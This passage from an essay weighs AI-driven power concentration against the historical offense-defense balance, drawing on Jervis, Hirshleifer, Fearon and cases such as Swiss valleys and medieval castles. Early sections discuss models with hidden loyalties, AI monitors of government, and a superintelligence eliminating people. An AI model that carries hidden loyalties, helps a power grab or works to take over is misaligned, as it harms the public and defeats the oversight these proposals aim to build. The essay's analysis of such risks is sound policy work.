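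Großmann wants institutions that keep watching for harm and can adapt when they find it. This is closer to distributed security than to a plan that relies on one perfectly aligned superintelligence. But Großmann still considers alignment an important way to reduce risk.

### How concentrated AI is now

In late 2026, the leading AI companies have similarly capable models. The research group Epoch AI compares models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026 gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, five points above the previous best, an OpenAI model. Six days later, Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reported that OpenAI's newest model had roughly tied Fable 5.2. The group of leading companies is still small. An article in the newsletter Interconnects counts only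 four substantial providers of closed models, which customers can use but not download.

Open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed models. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, trailed the best public closed models by about three months, and that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, trailed by about six. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026, compared with three months in its earlier estimate.

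An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, put the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, deliberately or not, so the private tests may well be a better guide.

All these figures cover only models that the public can use. The leading companies have stronger models that they haven't released, and outsiders can't tell how much stronger they are. In *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that an internal model had taken less than half an hour to work out where certain numbers in American encryption standards came from, after human searchers had tried and failed.

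Computing power is much less evenly spread than models. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If both sites ran the same model, Colossus 2 could run about 14 copies for every one at Huawei's.

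Epoch AI compared two sites rather than two countries, but the same reasoning applies to anyone who downloads an open model. A person with one copy and a few chips has a very capable assistant, while the owner of a huge data center has something more like the workforce of a large company. The small gap between open and closed models therefore makes AI power look more widely shared than it is.

### When three months is a long time

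The value of a lead depends on how fast AI is improving. The evaluation group METR measures this with a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. They were about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours.

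Suppose a follower is *L* months behind the leader and time horizons double every *d* months. The leader's time horizon is then longer by a factor of

2<sup>*L*/*d*</sup>

With a three-month lag, the factor is about 1.8 at today's pace. It would be 8 if time horizons doubled every month, and about 8,000 if they doubled every week.

Progress might speed up like this if companies automated AI research. 80,000 Hours thinks the first company to do so might gain a lasting lead if its rivals were already far enough behind or its first leap in ability was big enough. Guive Assadi puts the chance of a sudden explosion in AI software at 5 to 10 percent, which would make this unlikely but still far too likely to ignore.

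An AI that can do tasks 8,000 times as long isn't necessarily 8,000 times as powerful, and METR's tasks are mostly about software. Epoch AI found that AI progress had clearly accelerated on several measures, but warned that the speedup may be smaller for tasks whose results are hard to check.

The follower would probably speed up too. It might then stay three months behind even as the gap in ability grew, so the leader would have only three months to make a temporary advantage permanent. That may not be enough time to build an army of robots, but it could be enough to hack into one that someone else has built.

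### Spreading power without arming attackers

To make a dangerous lead easier to notice, governments could require companies to disclose what their best models can do and how they use them internally. They could also protect employees who report a plot. Auditors could check models for hidden loyalties, and better security inside the companies would make it harder to insert them. These measures would also help against misaligned AI, because an audit may uncover a bad goal whether a person put it there or it arose by accident.

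Others would limit what a leader could do. 80,000 Hours suggests writing contracts between AI companies and governments so that neither side gains too much influence. It also suggests training models to follow the law and to refuse to help with power grabs, which company rules for models already address.

Barak thinks a model's good character is a poor defense against tyranny. Human officials who receive a suspicious order can go home, read the news and talk to a neighbor. A model inside a classified facility has only the information its users give it, so it may be unable to tell a power grab from a legitimate operation. Barak also doesn't want AI systems to decide for themselves when to leak state secrets.

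Barak would instead give strong AI to the people who oversee the government, including legislators, judges and journalists. Officials can hide wrongdoing in more documents than a human investigator could read, but an AI monitor could read them all. Because the overseers could erase its memory afterward, it might be safe to show it far more secrets than any person sees. The monitor would have to come from a different supplier than the system it was checking, or both might share a hidden loyalty.

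These efforts could backfire. Giving officials more control over AI companies makes a takeover by executives harder but may make one by officials easier. Publicity about AI-enabled coups might also lead ambitious people to consider one, or convince them to seize power before somebody else does. For now, 80,000 Hours advises most people to keep the risk in mind rather than work on it directly.

Sharing access to the best AI would reduce the leader's advantage most directly. When a model is too dangerous to share with everyone, 80,000 Hours suggests giving it to several trusted bodies, such as Congress and independent auditors. It also proposes building data centers in democracies outside the United States, so that no single government controls most of the world's computing power.

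Wider access also helps attackers. Firefox's developers publish the code for security fixes before the updates reach users, and anyone who reads the code can learn where the weakness is. According to an October 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser.

Barak's answer is to offer powerful models to the public as a monitored service. A North Korean intelligence officer who risks only a refusal has little to lose by asking a model for help with a weapon. Monitoring makes asking much riskier because the request might expose the whole plan. To protect everyone else's privacy, Barak would let only AI monitors see conversations, under strict rules about what they may report.

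A monitored service lets many people use powerful AI, but the provider still controls it and could cut off a political opponent as easily as a terrorist. Releasing the model's weights openly removes that power, but the provider can then no longer catch terrorists by monitoring how people use the model.

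## How attack and defense affect the division of power in theory

Whether openly releasing a powerful AI model is worth that loss depends partly on what defenders can do with the model. Political scientists have asked a similar question about armies for decades, and economists have modeled it mathematically. Their models can't predict what AI will do, but they help separate several questions that people often conflate when they say AI favors attackers or defenders.

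### Jervis and the security dilemma

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) asked why countries that want only to be left alone still arm against one another. No world government protects them, so each has to protect itself, and what makes one country safer often makes its neighbors less safe. Jervis calls this the security dilemma. Before the First World War, for example, Britain needed a strong navy to protect its imports, but the same navy could take Germany's colonies and trade. Window bars, by contrast, protect a household without threatening its neighbors.

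The dilemma is worse when attack has the advantage. One of Jervis's tests for this is whether a country has to spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar a rival spends on forces that could attack. If 50 cents is enough, the country can offset a rival's extra $100 million with $50 million. The rival can answer with $25 million, and the buildup soon tapers off. If it takes two dollars to offset one, the same exchange runs from $100 million to $200 million to $400 million, and neither side has a good place to stop.

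Jervis also asks whether it is better to strike first with the forces one already has. If so, a crisis can set off the Hobbesian trap that worried the designers of active shields.

The dilemma also depends on whether countries can tell offensive arms from defensive ones. Forts can't be used to invade another country. Russia built its railroads with a wider gauge than its neighbors, which would have slowed an invading army in either direction. But many weapons are ambiguous. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga thought that whether a weapon was offensive depended on "which end of it you are looking at". Anti-aircraft missiles look defensive, yet Egypt needed them to cover its attack on Israel in 1973.

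Jervis combines the two conditions to describe four possible worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive arms look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful countries have to behave like aggressors. | The dilemma remains, but peaceful countries can often find policies that suit them all. |
| **Countries can tell them apart** | Aggression is possible, but an aggressor's purchases give warning. | Doubly safe. Peaceful countries have no reason to buy offensive arms. |

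Jervis thinks most of history has been closest to the top right. The air filters and virus detectors in Buterin's program belong at the bottom right. An AI system that finds flaws in software belongs somewhere in the top row, because its owner can use it either to repair programs or to break into them. A government that sees a rival building such a system can't tell which use the rival intends.

At his most hopeful, Jervis claims that a big enough advantage for defense makes conquest almost impossible and the lack of a world government much less important. But this assumes countries of roughly equal size. A country that is safe because it is far stronger than everyone else can exploit them from safety. The same would be true of a company or government that had by far the best AI and kept it in data centers that nobody could attack, because good defenses would protect its lead as well as everybody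 else's property.

A shift toward attack can leave countries better off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model in which two countries choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense is strong, because a few weapons are enough to keep the peace. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they have to pay for large arsenals and any war is a big one. When attack has a great advantage, war is likely but tends to be quick and do relatively little damage. However, a quick war fought with an engineered plague could kill nearly everyone.

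### Can anyone measure the balance?

Critics have complained that the offense-defense balance has no agreed definition and can't be measured. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (1998), Glaser and Kaufmann respond by defining it as the cost of the forces an attacker would need to capture territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If the defender has spent $1 billion and an attacker would need $3 billion, the balance is three to one in the defender's favor.

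This definition is clear enough to be useful, but the ratio may change with the amount spent. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, give the example of a country that builds a wall along its border. If the country can afford only half the wall, an invader can walk around the end. If it doubles its spending and closes the gap, the wall becomes far more than twice as effective. Glaser and Kaufmann's definition allows for this because it starts from what a particular defender has deployed, while a similar definition by Sean Lynn-Jones does not, because it uses one ratio for every level of spending.

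An attack can also succeed to different degrees. A cyberattack on a power grid might black out one town or half a country, and the attacker may not know in advance which. The choice of units matters too, because two countries might spend the same number of dollars on a war but get very different amounts of fighting strength or suffer very different amounts of hardship.

Even with an agreed definition, people have to guess whether weapons that have seen little use favor attack or defense. Writing five years after the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, Jervis declined to give a firm judgment on whether cheap missiles had given the advantage back to defenders. Early studies suggested they had, since a $20,000 missile could destroy a tank worth half a million dollars, but closer study cast doubt on this. European leaders made a far more damaging mistake in 1914, when most of them expected attack to win quickly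 and it failed against trenches and machine guns.

Some scholars doubt that we can learn much about a country's intentions from its choice of weapons. Blagden's *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (2021) attributes this view to "offensive realists", who think that countries generally seek as much power as they can safely get. An aggressor has good reason to conceal its plans, and defensive arms can help it do so. Jervis acknowledges a version of this problem. Hitler built a line of forts in the west, and the German foreign minister said in 1936 that they would change how the countries of Central Europe behaved, because France could no longer enter Germany to help them.

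These criticisms seriously weaken the idea that a whole era has one balance between attack and defense, but they matter less for comparisons of a particular attack with a particular defense. Garfinkel and Dafoe define a balance only for a given objective, form of conflict and set of opponents. On that definition, whether AI favors defense depends on the kind of attack, and we can infer little about disease from a good answer about computer security.

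### How the weak can win more than their share

The weaker side in a conflict often wins a larger share than its resources would suggest. If its rival has nine times its resources, for example, it may still win much more than a tenth of whatever they fight over. Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, explains that the weaker side has less to lose by fighting, so it puts a larger part of what it has into the struggle. Hirshleifer thought this helped to explain why governments redistribute income from rich to poor.

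In Hirshleifer's model, each side divides its resources between fighting and production. Everything they produce goes into a common pool, and their fighting efforts determine how they split it. If *F*<sub>1</sub> and *F*<sub>2</sub> are the two efforts, side 1 wins the share

*F*<sub>1</sub><sup>*m*</sup> / (*F*<sub>1</sub><sup>*m*</sup> + *F*<sub>2</sub><sup>*m*</sup>)

The number *m* measures how decisive the conflict is, or how strongly an advantage in fighting effort turns into an advantage in what is won. If one side fights twice as hard as the other, it wins twice as much as the other when *m* is 1, eight times as much when *m* is 3, and about 1.4 times as much when *m* is 0.5.

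Let the strong side have 90 units of resources and the weak side 10, and let each unit that goes into production add one unit to the pool. Suppose the weak side puts all 10 of its units into fighting. With *m* at 1, the strong side then receives

*F*<sub>1</sub> / (*F*<sub>1</sub> + 10) × (90 − *F*<sub>1</sub>)

This is largest when *F*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> + 20*F*<sub>1</sub> = 900, so *F*<sub>1</sub> is about 21.6. The strong side's share is 21.6/31.6, or about 68 percent.

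We also have to check that the weak side is right to put everything into fighting. If it moved a little effort back into production, it would keep only 32 percent of the extra output, or about 0.3 units for each unit moved. It would lose about 1.5 units because its share of the pool would shrink. In fact it would like to put about 25 units into fighting, but it has only 10. Neither side can do better by changing its choice alone, and the same is true at the other two levels of decisiveness in this table:

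| Decisiveness (*m*) | Strong side's fighting effort | Strong side's share | Strong side's income | Weak side's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 | 56% | 41 | 32 |
| 1 | 22 | 68% | 47 | 22 |
| 3 | 21 | 90% | 62 | 7 |

If nobody fought and each side kept what it produced, the strong side would have an income of 90 and the weak side 10. So when decisiveness is low, fighting doubles or triples the weak side's income and roughly halves the strong side's. At a decisiveness of about 3, each side's share of the income matches its share of the resources. Above that level, the strong side gains relative to the weak one, although both are poorer than they would be in peace.

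An arms race can make both sides even poorer. Heley (2022), in *The Paradox of Power*, restates Hirshleifer's equations and points out that if both sides increase their fighting effort in proportion, their shares stay the same but there is less to divide.

Decisiveness matters a great deal for power concentration because it determines how much a side gains from a lead. It is different from the offense-defense balance, since Hirshleifer's model has no attacker or defender, only two sides competing for a pool. For example, if two armies of drones wear each other down over several years, the smaller one may win a decent settlement. But if slightly better software lets one army disable all of the other's drones in an afternoon, that small lead may win it everything.

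The model may be too favorable to the weak side, because the strong side can't eliminate it. The weak side always wins something as long as it makes some effort. In the example, the weak side produces nothing and lives entirely on what it takes from the strong side, which would have an obvious interest in getting rid of it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to get rid of people. The model therefore offers no reassurance to anyone who thinks extermination would be feasible.

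The model also assumes that one unit of fighting effort does as much for the weak side as for the strong. If better weapons made each of the strong side's units count for ten, its share would rise from 68 percent to about 90 percent, even with decisiveness at 1. It would also need to devote only about 8.5 units to fighting instead of 21.6. A superintelligence facing human soldiers might have an advantage far greater than tenfold.

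The example may also overstate how much the weak side would fight, because it assumes that the two sides' output adds up and neither needs the other's work. Hirshleifer's full equations allow each side's work to make the other's more valuable, as when countries trade heavily. The weak side would then keep some people at work, because the pool would shrink sharply without them. This gives both sides a reason for restraint, but only if the weak side has something useful to contribute.

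Finally, both sides in the model choose once, at the same time, and no court protects what anyone produces. The model therefore leaves out concern for future trust, which Assadi's argument about Alaska depends on.

### Why more effort can help attackers and then defenders

AI could greatly increase the effort available to both attackers and defenders. A company that once had ten people looking for flaws in its software might have the equivalent of ten thousand, and so might a gang of thieves. Garfinkel and Dafoe examine how the offense-defense balance changes when both sides scale up, and find that in several cases attackers benefit at first and defenders benefit later.

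Their model of an invasion shows why. Suppose an army has to defend ten places where an enemy might cross the border. Only 1,000 soldiers can usefully fight at any one place, and an attacker loses two soldiers for every defender it overcomes. The defender spreads its soldiers evenly because it doesn't know where the attack will come, while the attacker can concentrate its soldiers where it chooses.

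With 1,000 soldiers on each side, the defender has 100 at each crossing. The attacker sends everyone to one crossing, loses 200, and gets 800 through. With 3,000 on each side, the attacker fills three crossings and gets 1,200 through. But with 5,000 on each side, the defender has 500 at each crossing. That is enough to stop the 1,000 attackers who can fit there, so nobody gets through.

Software works in a similar way. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side finds any given flaw with probability *f*, independently of the other. If the defender finds a flaw, it repairs it. The attacker can use only the flaws that it finds and the defender misses, so on average it has

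100 × *f* × (1 − *f*)

usable flaws. If each side finds a tenth of the flaws, the attacker has about 9. If each finds half, the attacker has 25. If each finds nine-tenths, the attacker is back to 9. Better tools for everybody therefore make the program less safe at first and safer later, and the turning point comes when each side finds half the flaws.

The average number of usable flaws can be misleading, because an attacker may need only one. If both sides find 99 percent of the flaws, the attacker has about one usable flaw on average and a 63 percent chance of having at least one. To cut that chance to about 1 percent, both sides would have to find 99.99 percent. The average may matter to a thief who wants to rob many small firms, but a saboteur who needs to get into one power station cares about whether there are any usable flaws.

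The timing of access also matters. If only the defender has the better tool, and finds 90 percent of the flaws while the attacker finds 50 percent, the attacker has on average 5 usable flaws out of every 100. If only the attacker has the tool and the rates are reversed, the average is 45. This is a good argument for giving defenders a new system first, even if the developer plans to release it widely later.

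Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that nobody adds new flaws during the search. In practice, programmers add them all the time, so defenders have to find flaws faster than programmers make them. The example also assumes that everybody installs the repairs. On the other hand, if both sides use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws. This helps the defender, because the attacker can't use a flaw that the defender has also found.

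The pattern holds only if the defender can cover every route of attack and full coverage makes each route safe. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is possible for a warship under missile attack. Suppose the ship fires one interceptor at each missile, each interceptor works 90 percent of the time, and every missile that gets through hits. An attack with 10 missiles then produces one hit on average, and an attack with 100 produces ten, even though the number of interceptors has grown in proportion. The ship can't build a solid wall of interceptors because they would get in one another's way. Swarms of defensive drones might do better, since drones can hover around a target and coordinate their movements.

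Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens for later research. Disease may not follow the same pattern as software, because it is far from clear that anyone can cover every route by which a new virus might spread. Their work supports the hope that a large increase in AI labor will eventually favor defenders, but mainly in computer security, and even there the dangerous period may come first.

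### What the decisive weapon costs

How well a defense works doesn't settle who will hold power, because even a very effective defense may be so expensive that only a government can afford it. In *You and the Atom Bomb* (1945), Orwell argued that the price of weapons has shaped much of political history. He thought that despotism tends to follow when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, while ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple, because such a weapon "gives claws to the weak". He counted tanks, battleships and bombers as tyrannical weapons, and rifles, longbows and hand grenades as democratic ones.

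The atomic bomb seemed to Orwell the most tyrannical weapon yet, because only three or four countries could make it. Those countries might agree never to use it on one another, and would then go on ruling everybody else. Each would be safe from conquest, and their subjects would have less hope of revolt than ever. Orwell thought a bomb as cheap and easy to make as a bicycle might have ended the centralized police state, but it might also have plunged the world back into barbarism. Such a bomb is close to Bostrom's example of a nuclear weapon that anyone could make at home.

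The historian Carroll Quigley treated the cost of weapons and the strength of defense as separate influences. In Quigley (1983), *Introduction to Weapons Systems and Political Stability*, the balance between attack and defense mainly determines the size of political units. States grow when attack is strong, because rulers can force obedience over a wide area, and they shrink and multiply when defense is strong, because more people can successfully refuse orders.

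The cost of weapons affects who rules inside each state. Quigley calls a weapon cheap if an ordinary person can buy it with a year's savings or less, and easy to use if that person can learn it in weeks or months. By this standard, weapons were most accessible to ordinary people around 1880. An American could buy a Winchester rifle or a Colt revolver for not much more than $100, and these were probably the best weapons anyone had, including the government. Quigley thinks that such conditions encourage majority rule, and that expensive weapons encourage authoritarian government.

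The strength of defense and its cost can have opposite effects on how widely power is spread. Around the year 1100, defense was strong in Europe, but it depended mainly on castles, which fewer than one man in a hundred could afford. Power was therefore divided among many lords, while the peasants who lived under them had almost none. This is a problem for Buterin's suggestion that easy defense lets small communities govern themselves. Easy defense may do so where it is also cheap, as in the mountains of Switzerland, but where it is expensive, it may only give each community a ruler whom nobody can remove.

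Quigley's theory covers about six thousand years with a handful of turning points, and it allows the size of states to lag behind changes in weapons by as much as a century, so almost any history could be made to fit it. Its distinction between the two influences is safer to use than any prediction about their effects.

Cheap weapons don't reliably bring peace, either. Marginal Revolution's *Weapons, Wealth, and the Fates of Societies* (2026) quotes a theory that deadly weapons deter people from fighting but also make early death more likely, which gives people less reason to invest in their future. The deterrent effect is stronger where work and saving bring good returns, and the resulting peace makes people richer. When returns are poor, people stop planning ahead and become more violent, and deadlier weapons make this worse.

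In *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, Deudney (2024) describes the worry that nuclear weapons might leak to groups as small as gangs or cults, and the worry that a world government strong enough to prevent this could become a despotism. In his earlier book, *Bounding Power*, Deudney looks for a way to avoid both outcomes. As the interviewer Luis Cabrera summarizes it, the remedy could include a global agency that holds part of the launch codes. The weapons would remain expensive and few, but no government could fire them alone. Buterin's plan to require three signatures for AI chips divides control in much the same way.

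Whether AI is a cheap weapon or an expensive one depends on what proves decisive. If one copy of a model is enough to do great harm, then an open-weight model is cheap by Quigley's standard. If the side that can run the most copies wins, the decisive weapon is the data center, which is expensive like a castle rather than cheap like a Winchester rifle. AI could easily be both, in which case small groups would be able to cause destruction while a few large owners kept the power to rule.

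Strong defense does not guarantee that power is widely spread, and distributed security needs both. A family that can buy and run its own air filter is protected without depending on anyone. A defensive AI that runs only in an enormous data center might protect the family just as well, but its owner could threaten to switch it off.

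## Periods when defense had the advantage

Defense has been strong in several periods of history, but ordinary people did well in only some of them. In *d/acc*, Buterin asks for defense like that of Switzerland and the hills of Southeast Asia, "not like the lords and castles of medieval feudalism". Strong defense protected somebody in all of these places, but they differed in what protection cost, who could pay for it, and whether law or shared values helped the people who couldn't.

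### Swiss valleys

In 1315 an Austrian army marched into central Switzerland along a narrow road between a hillside and a lake. Men from the valleys ambushed it near Morgarten and drove many of the knights into the water. In terrain like this, a large army can't use its numbers and cavalry can't charge. The Swiss fought mainly with halberds and later with pikes. Both weapons were cheap enough for a community of farmers to defend itself without a lord.

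In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin gives the mountains much of the credit for Switzerland's decentralized government, in which provinces called cantons keep considerable power and voters decide major questions by referendum. Buterin also credits excellent political strategy, which may deserve the larger share. The Tyrol is just as mountainous, yet the Habsburgs ruled it for most of the period from 1363 to 1918. Most Swiss people live on the lower land north of the Alps, and a French army overran the country within months in 1798. Historians also stress the valleys' alliances with towns such as Lucerne, Zurich and Bern.

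They disagree about the Second World War too. In 1940 the Swiss army began moving most of its troops into fortified positions in the Alps. The troops there would have been very hard to dislodge, but the plan would have left most of the population under occupation. The fortifications may have helped deter Hitler. But he also had no use for Switzerland as a battlefield, and he benefited from its neutrality because it bought German gold and let German goods cross the Alps to Italy by rail.

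Law mattered both within Switzerland and in its relations with other countries. In 1815 the great powers formally recognized Swiss neutrality, partly because each preferred a neutral Switzerland to one controlled by a rival. Within the country, many people had no right to take part in government. After conquering the Aargau in 1415, the Swiss governed parts of it as subject land for almost four centuries, and Swiss women could not vote in national elections until 1971.

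### The hills of Southeast Asia

A much larger upland region, covering about 2.5 million square kilometers, stretches from Vietnam to northeastern India and is home to 80 to 100 million members of minority peoples. In *The Art of Not Being Governed*, Scott argues that many of them descend from people who fled civilization in the valleys, though their lowland neighbors have often regarded them as leftovers from an earlier stage of civilization.

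The lowland kingdoms depended on irrigated rice, which grows in permanent fields that officials can easily count and tax. Land was plentiful but people were scarce, with about 5.5 per square kilometer in 1600, compared with roughly 35 in India and China. Kings therefore fought wars mainly to capture people, and most early subjects were slaves, captives or their descendants. But families could escape into the hills, so, as Scott puts it, "the more a state pressed its subjects, the fewer subjects it had". An army pursuing them had to follow narrow jungle paths where malaria was common and ambushes were easy. Hill farmers moved their fields every few years and often grew root crops, which can stay hidden in the ground until needed.

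Even the poor could afford this protection, but it meant giving up cities and permanent fields. Scott describes hill societies as generally more equal than those in the valleys, with higher status for women, though some hill groups raided their neighbors for slaves.

In *A zone of refuge in Southeast Asia?* (2010), the historian Victor Lieberman disputes much of this history. Scott writes that the flight from the Burmese and Thai kingdoms is "amply documented", but Lieberman finds little evidence of it and points out that Scott hardly uses Burmese documents. Lieberman also thinks Scott underestimates the kings' reach. Scott argues that they couldn't collect grain from more than 300 kilometers away, but Burmese capitals obtained large amounts of rice from 700 kilometers away. *Zomia reconsidered* (2010), a post on the blog Understanding Society, describes another of Lieberman's objections,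 that the hill peoples of Borneo also shifted their fields and spoke many local languages, although they had no powerful lowland state to flee.

A reader of the blog replied that people who slip away from a state rarely appear in its archives. That is reasonable in general, but Burmese officials did record unauthorized movements, sometimes in detail.

Other critics question Scott's reasoning. A review in the London Review of Books points out that a way of life can make taxation difficult even if nobody adopted it for that reason. The historian Mandy Sadan (2010) notes that in the 1820s, relatives of the Kachin, one of the best-known hill peoples, lived in the lowlands of Assam and still practiced the religion that scholars associate with hill farming. Sadan also doubts that "anarchist" fits societies where kinship and ritual controlled so much of people's lives.

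These criticisms mostly concern why people lived in the hills. The evidence that the hills limited what kings could do remains fairly strong, but the evidence that large numbers of oppressed people escaped there is much weaker. People who escaped a king were still not safe from other hill people. Lieberman notes that hill groups enslaved many of the captives they took from one another. Scott writes that by about 1950, roads, aircraft and telephones had made the hills a far less effective refuge.

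### Castles

A stone castle allowed a few dozen soldiers to hold off an army for months. The attackers had to break through the walls, dig under them or starve the garrison, and their own food might run out first. But few people could afford a castle. King Henry II of England spent about £1,400 on Orford Castle in the 1160s and 1170s, which was more than 900 years' pay for a foot soldier earning about a penny a day.

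The defensive advantage of castles had terrible results for many peasants during the civil war of King Stephen's reign (1135–1154), when lords built them without royal permission. A monk at Peterborough wrote that the lords forced local people to build the castles, filled them with evil men, and imprisoned and tortured anyone who seemed to have money. Stephen could stop a lord only by besieging him, and he couldn't besiege them all. The peasants had no hope of besieging any of them. Historians point out that Peterborough was in one of the worst-affected areas, so the monk's account may not describe the whole country.

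Henry II, a stronger king who succeeded Stephen, brought some relief. He demolished many of the castles, and his courts gave free tenants a quick way to recover land wrongly taken from them. But unfree peasants generally couldn't use those courts against their own lords. In 1215 the barons forced King John to accept Magna Carta. Its best-known promises protected free men, which left out a large part of the rural population. The barons had won legal protection largely because they could defend themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares fear a similar arrangement among AI systems, which might respect one another's property but no one else's.

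### Walls that could stop cannon

After siege guns made tall castle walls obsolete, Italian engineers developed fortresses with low, thick walls backed by packed earth to absorb cannonballs. Arrow-shaped platforms called bastions stuck out from the walls, so guns on one bastion could fire along the front of the next and leave attackers nowhere to shelter. An army usually had to approach by digging trenches, which could take months.

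The historian Geoffrey Parker gives examples of the enormous cost of fortification in *The Military Revolution* (1988). In the 1530s the pope's engineers planned to surround Rome with 18 bastions, but the pope gave up the project in 1542, after a single bastion had cost 44,000 ducats. The republic of Siena began an ambitious program of fortification in 1553. When its enemies attacked the next year, many of the works were unfinished, and Siena had spent so much on them that it had no money left for an army to relieve the city. It surrendered in 1555 and lost its independence.

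Parker argues that the new fortresses also made war more expensive for attackers, who needed larger armies to surround them. Only states that could collect a lot of tax could afford such armies, so the fortresses helped large states grow stronger. Critics dispute this. John Lynn found that French siege armies did not grow much as the new fortresses spread, and he attributed the growth of the French army largely to the country's population and wealth. Jeremy Black argued that governments had to become stronger before they could raise such large armies.

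Small states could also benefit from the new walls if they were rich. The Dutch Republic paid for its fortresses with the profits of trade and held out against Spain, which was far larger. Because the walls were expensive, they seem to have helped states that were wealthy and good at collecting taxes more than states that were merely large.

The same design could also be used against a city's own inhabitants. After unrest in the Netherlands, the Spanish governor, the Duke of Alba, built a fortress at Antwerp mainly to control the city. In 1576, unpaid Spanish soldiers came out of the fortress, looted Antwerp and killed thousands of people.

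### Safe rulers and frequent wars

James Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, found that European wars were more common when defense was strong, although many political scientists expect strong defense to make war rarer. Fearon took long wars with few decisive battles as a sign that defense was strong. On this measure, defense was much stronger in the age of fortresses before the French Revolution than in the century after Napoleon.

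| | 1648–1789 | 1815–1913 |
|---|---|---|
| Wars with great powers on both sides | 20 (0.14 a year) | 4 (0.04 a year) |
| Wars involving at least one great power | 32 (0.22 a year) | 18 (0.18 a year) |
| Median length of the wars involving at least one | 4 years | Under 10 months |
| Average battle deaths of great powers in those wars | 152,000 | 39,000 |

Fearon's explanation is that strong defense made war safer for rulers. A king who attacked might gain or lose a border town, but an enemy was unlikely to reach his capital. From 1648 until the French Revolution, no monarch of a major power lost the throne to an enemy or to a revolt after a war. Napoleon's large, fast-moving armies changed this. In a study Fearon cites, covering 1815 to 1975, 44 percent of the governments that started and lost a war fell violently during the war or within three years of its end.

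A small calculation shows why the safer kind of war can be more tempting. Suppose two equally strong rulers compete for a region, and each cares more about keeping a last province than about gaining an extra one. Fearon represents this by giving a share *x* of the region the value √*x*. If war brings either total victory or total defeat, with equal chances, its expected value is

(√0 + √1) / 2 = 0.5

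A guaranteed 25 percent of the region has the same value, because √0.25 is 0.5. Both rulers therefore prefer peace to war as long as each gets more than 25 percent. Now suppose that war can also end in a stalemate that leaves each with half, and that the three results are equally likely. The expected value of war becomes

(√0 + √0.5 + √1) / 3 ≈ 0.57

This is worth as much as a guaranteed 32 percent of the region, so each ruler now demands at least that much to stay at peace. Fewer divisions of the region satisfy both of them, so negotiations are more likely to fail.

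Natural defenses that protect one country may make it more dangerous to others, as in Britain's case. The English Channel protected Britain from invasion, yet in the data Fearon uses, Britain fought 19 wars between 1815 and the late twentieth century. That was more than twice as many as Germany, which had the most exposed borders of any great power. Many of Britain's wars were colonial. The Channel made it safer for Britain to fight in Asia and Africa, but it did not protect the people Britain fought there.

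Fearon's evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because the later period had only four wars between great powers and strong defense was not the only thing that changed. After the French Revolution, for example, kings had to worry more about justifying a war to their own people. Two other patterns support the usual theory. Great powers have avoided fighting one another since they acquired nuclear weapons, which make conquest extremely dangerous. And 59 of the 67 wars between states since 1815 were between countries that shared a border or had less than 150 miles of water between them, as we would expect if distance helps defenders.

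The balance between offense and defense may also matter less than either side of this debate assumes. In *The Past and Future of War*, Lebow examined wars since 1648 and concluded that leading and rising powers fought much more often for standing than for security or material gain. Better defenses would do little to satisfy a ruler who wants prestige.

### The Western Front

By the end of 1914, lines of trenches ran from the North Sea to the Swiss border. Barbed wire slowed attackers while machine guns and artillery killed them. Attackers who broke through had to advance on foot over ruined ground, while the defender brought in fresh troops by train. On July 1, 1916, the first day of the Battle of the Somme, the British army suffered more than 57,000 casualties. After four and a half months it had advanced about six miles.

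Few European leaders had expected trench defenses to be so strong. Germany's war plan depended on defeating France in about six weeks, before Russia was ready. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, argues that war is far more likely when conquest is easy, and that a mistaken belief in easy conquest is dangerous too. On this account, the strength of the trenches could not prevent the war because the leaders it might have deterred did not know about it.

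Fearon asks why, in that case, the great powers of Europe stayed at peace with one another from 1890 to 1914, when faith in attack was at its height. He answers that this faith had two effects. Leaders who expected quick, decisive wars were cautious because they knew they might lose everything, but once a crisis began, they also feared letting the other side strike first. Fearon complains that scholars developed the theory largely from the First World War and then tested it on the same war. Van Evera also examines ancient China, the United States and the rest of European history since 1789, so the theory does not depend on this one case.

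A trench takes few resources to dig, but holding hundreds of miles of trenches took millions of men and a constant supply of shells, which only large industrial countries could provide. Belgium had modern forts at Liège and a treaty of 1839 in which the great powers guaranteed its neutrality. German howitzers destroyed the forts within two weeks. The treaty helped bring Britain into the war, but it didn't stop the invasion.

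The German army then dug in on the land it had taken, and strong defense protected its conquests for four years. During the occupation, Germany deported about 120,000 Belgians for forced labor. Strong defense helps whoever holds the territory when it takes effect, including an invader who has just seized it.

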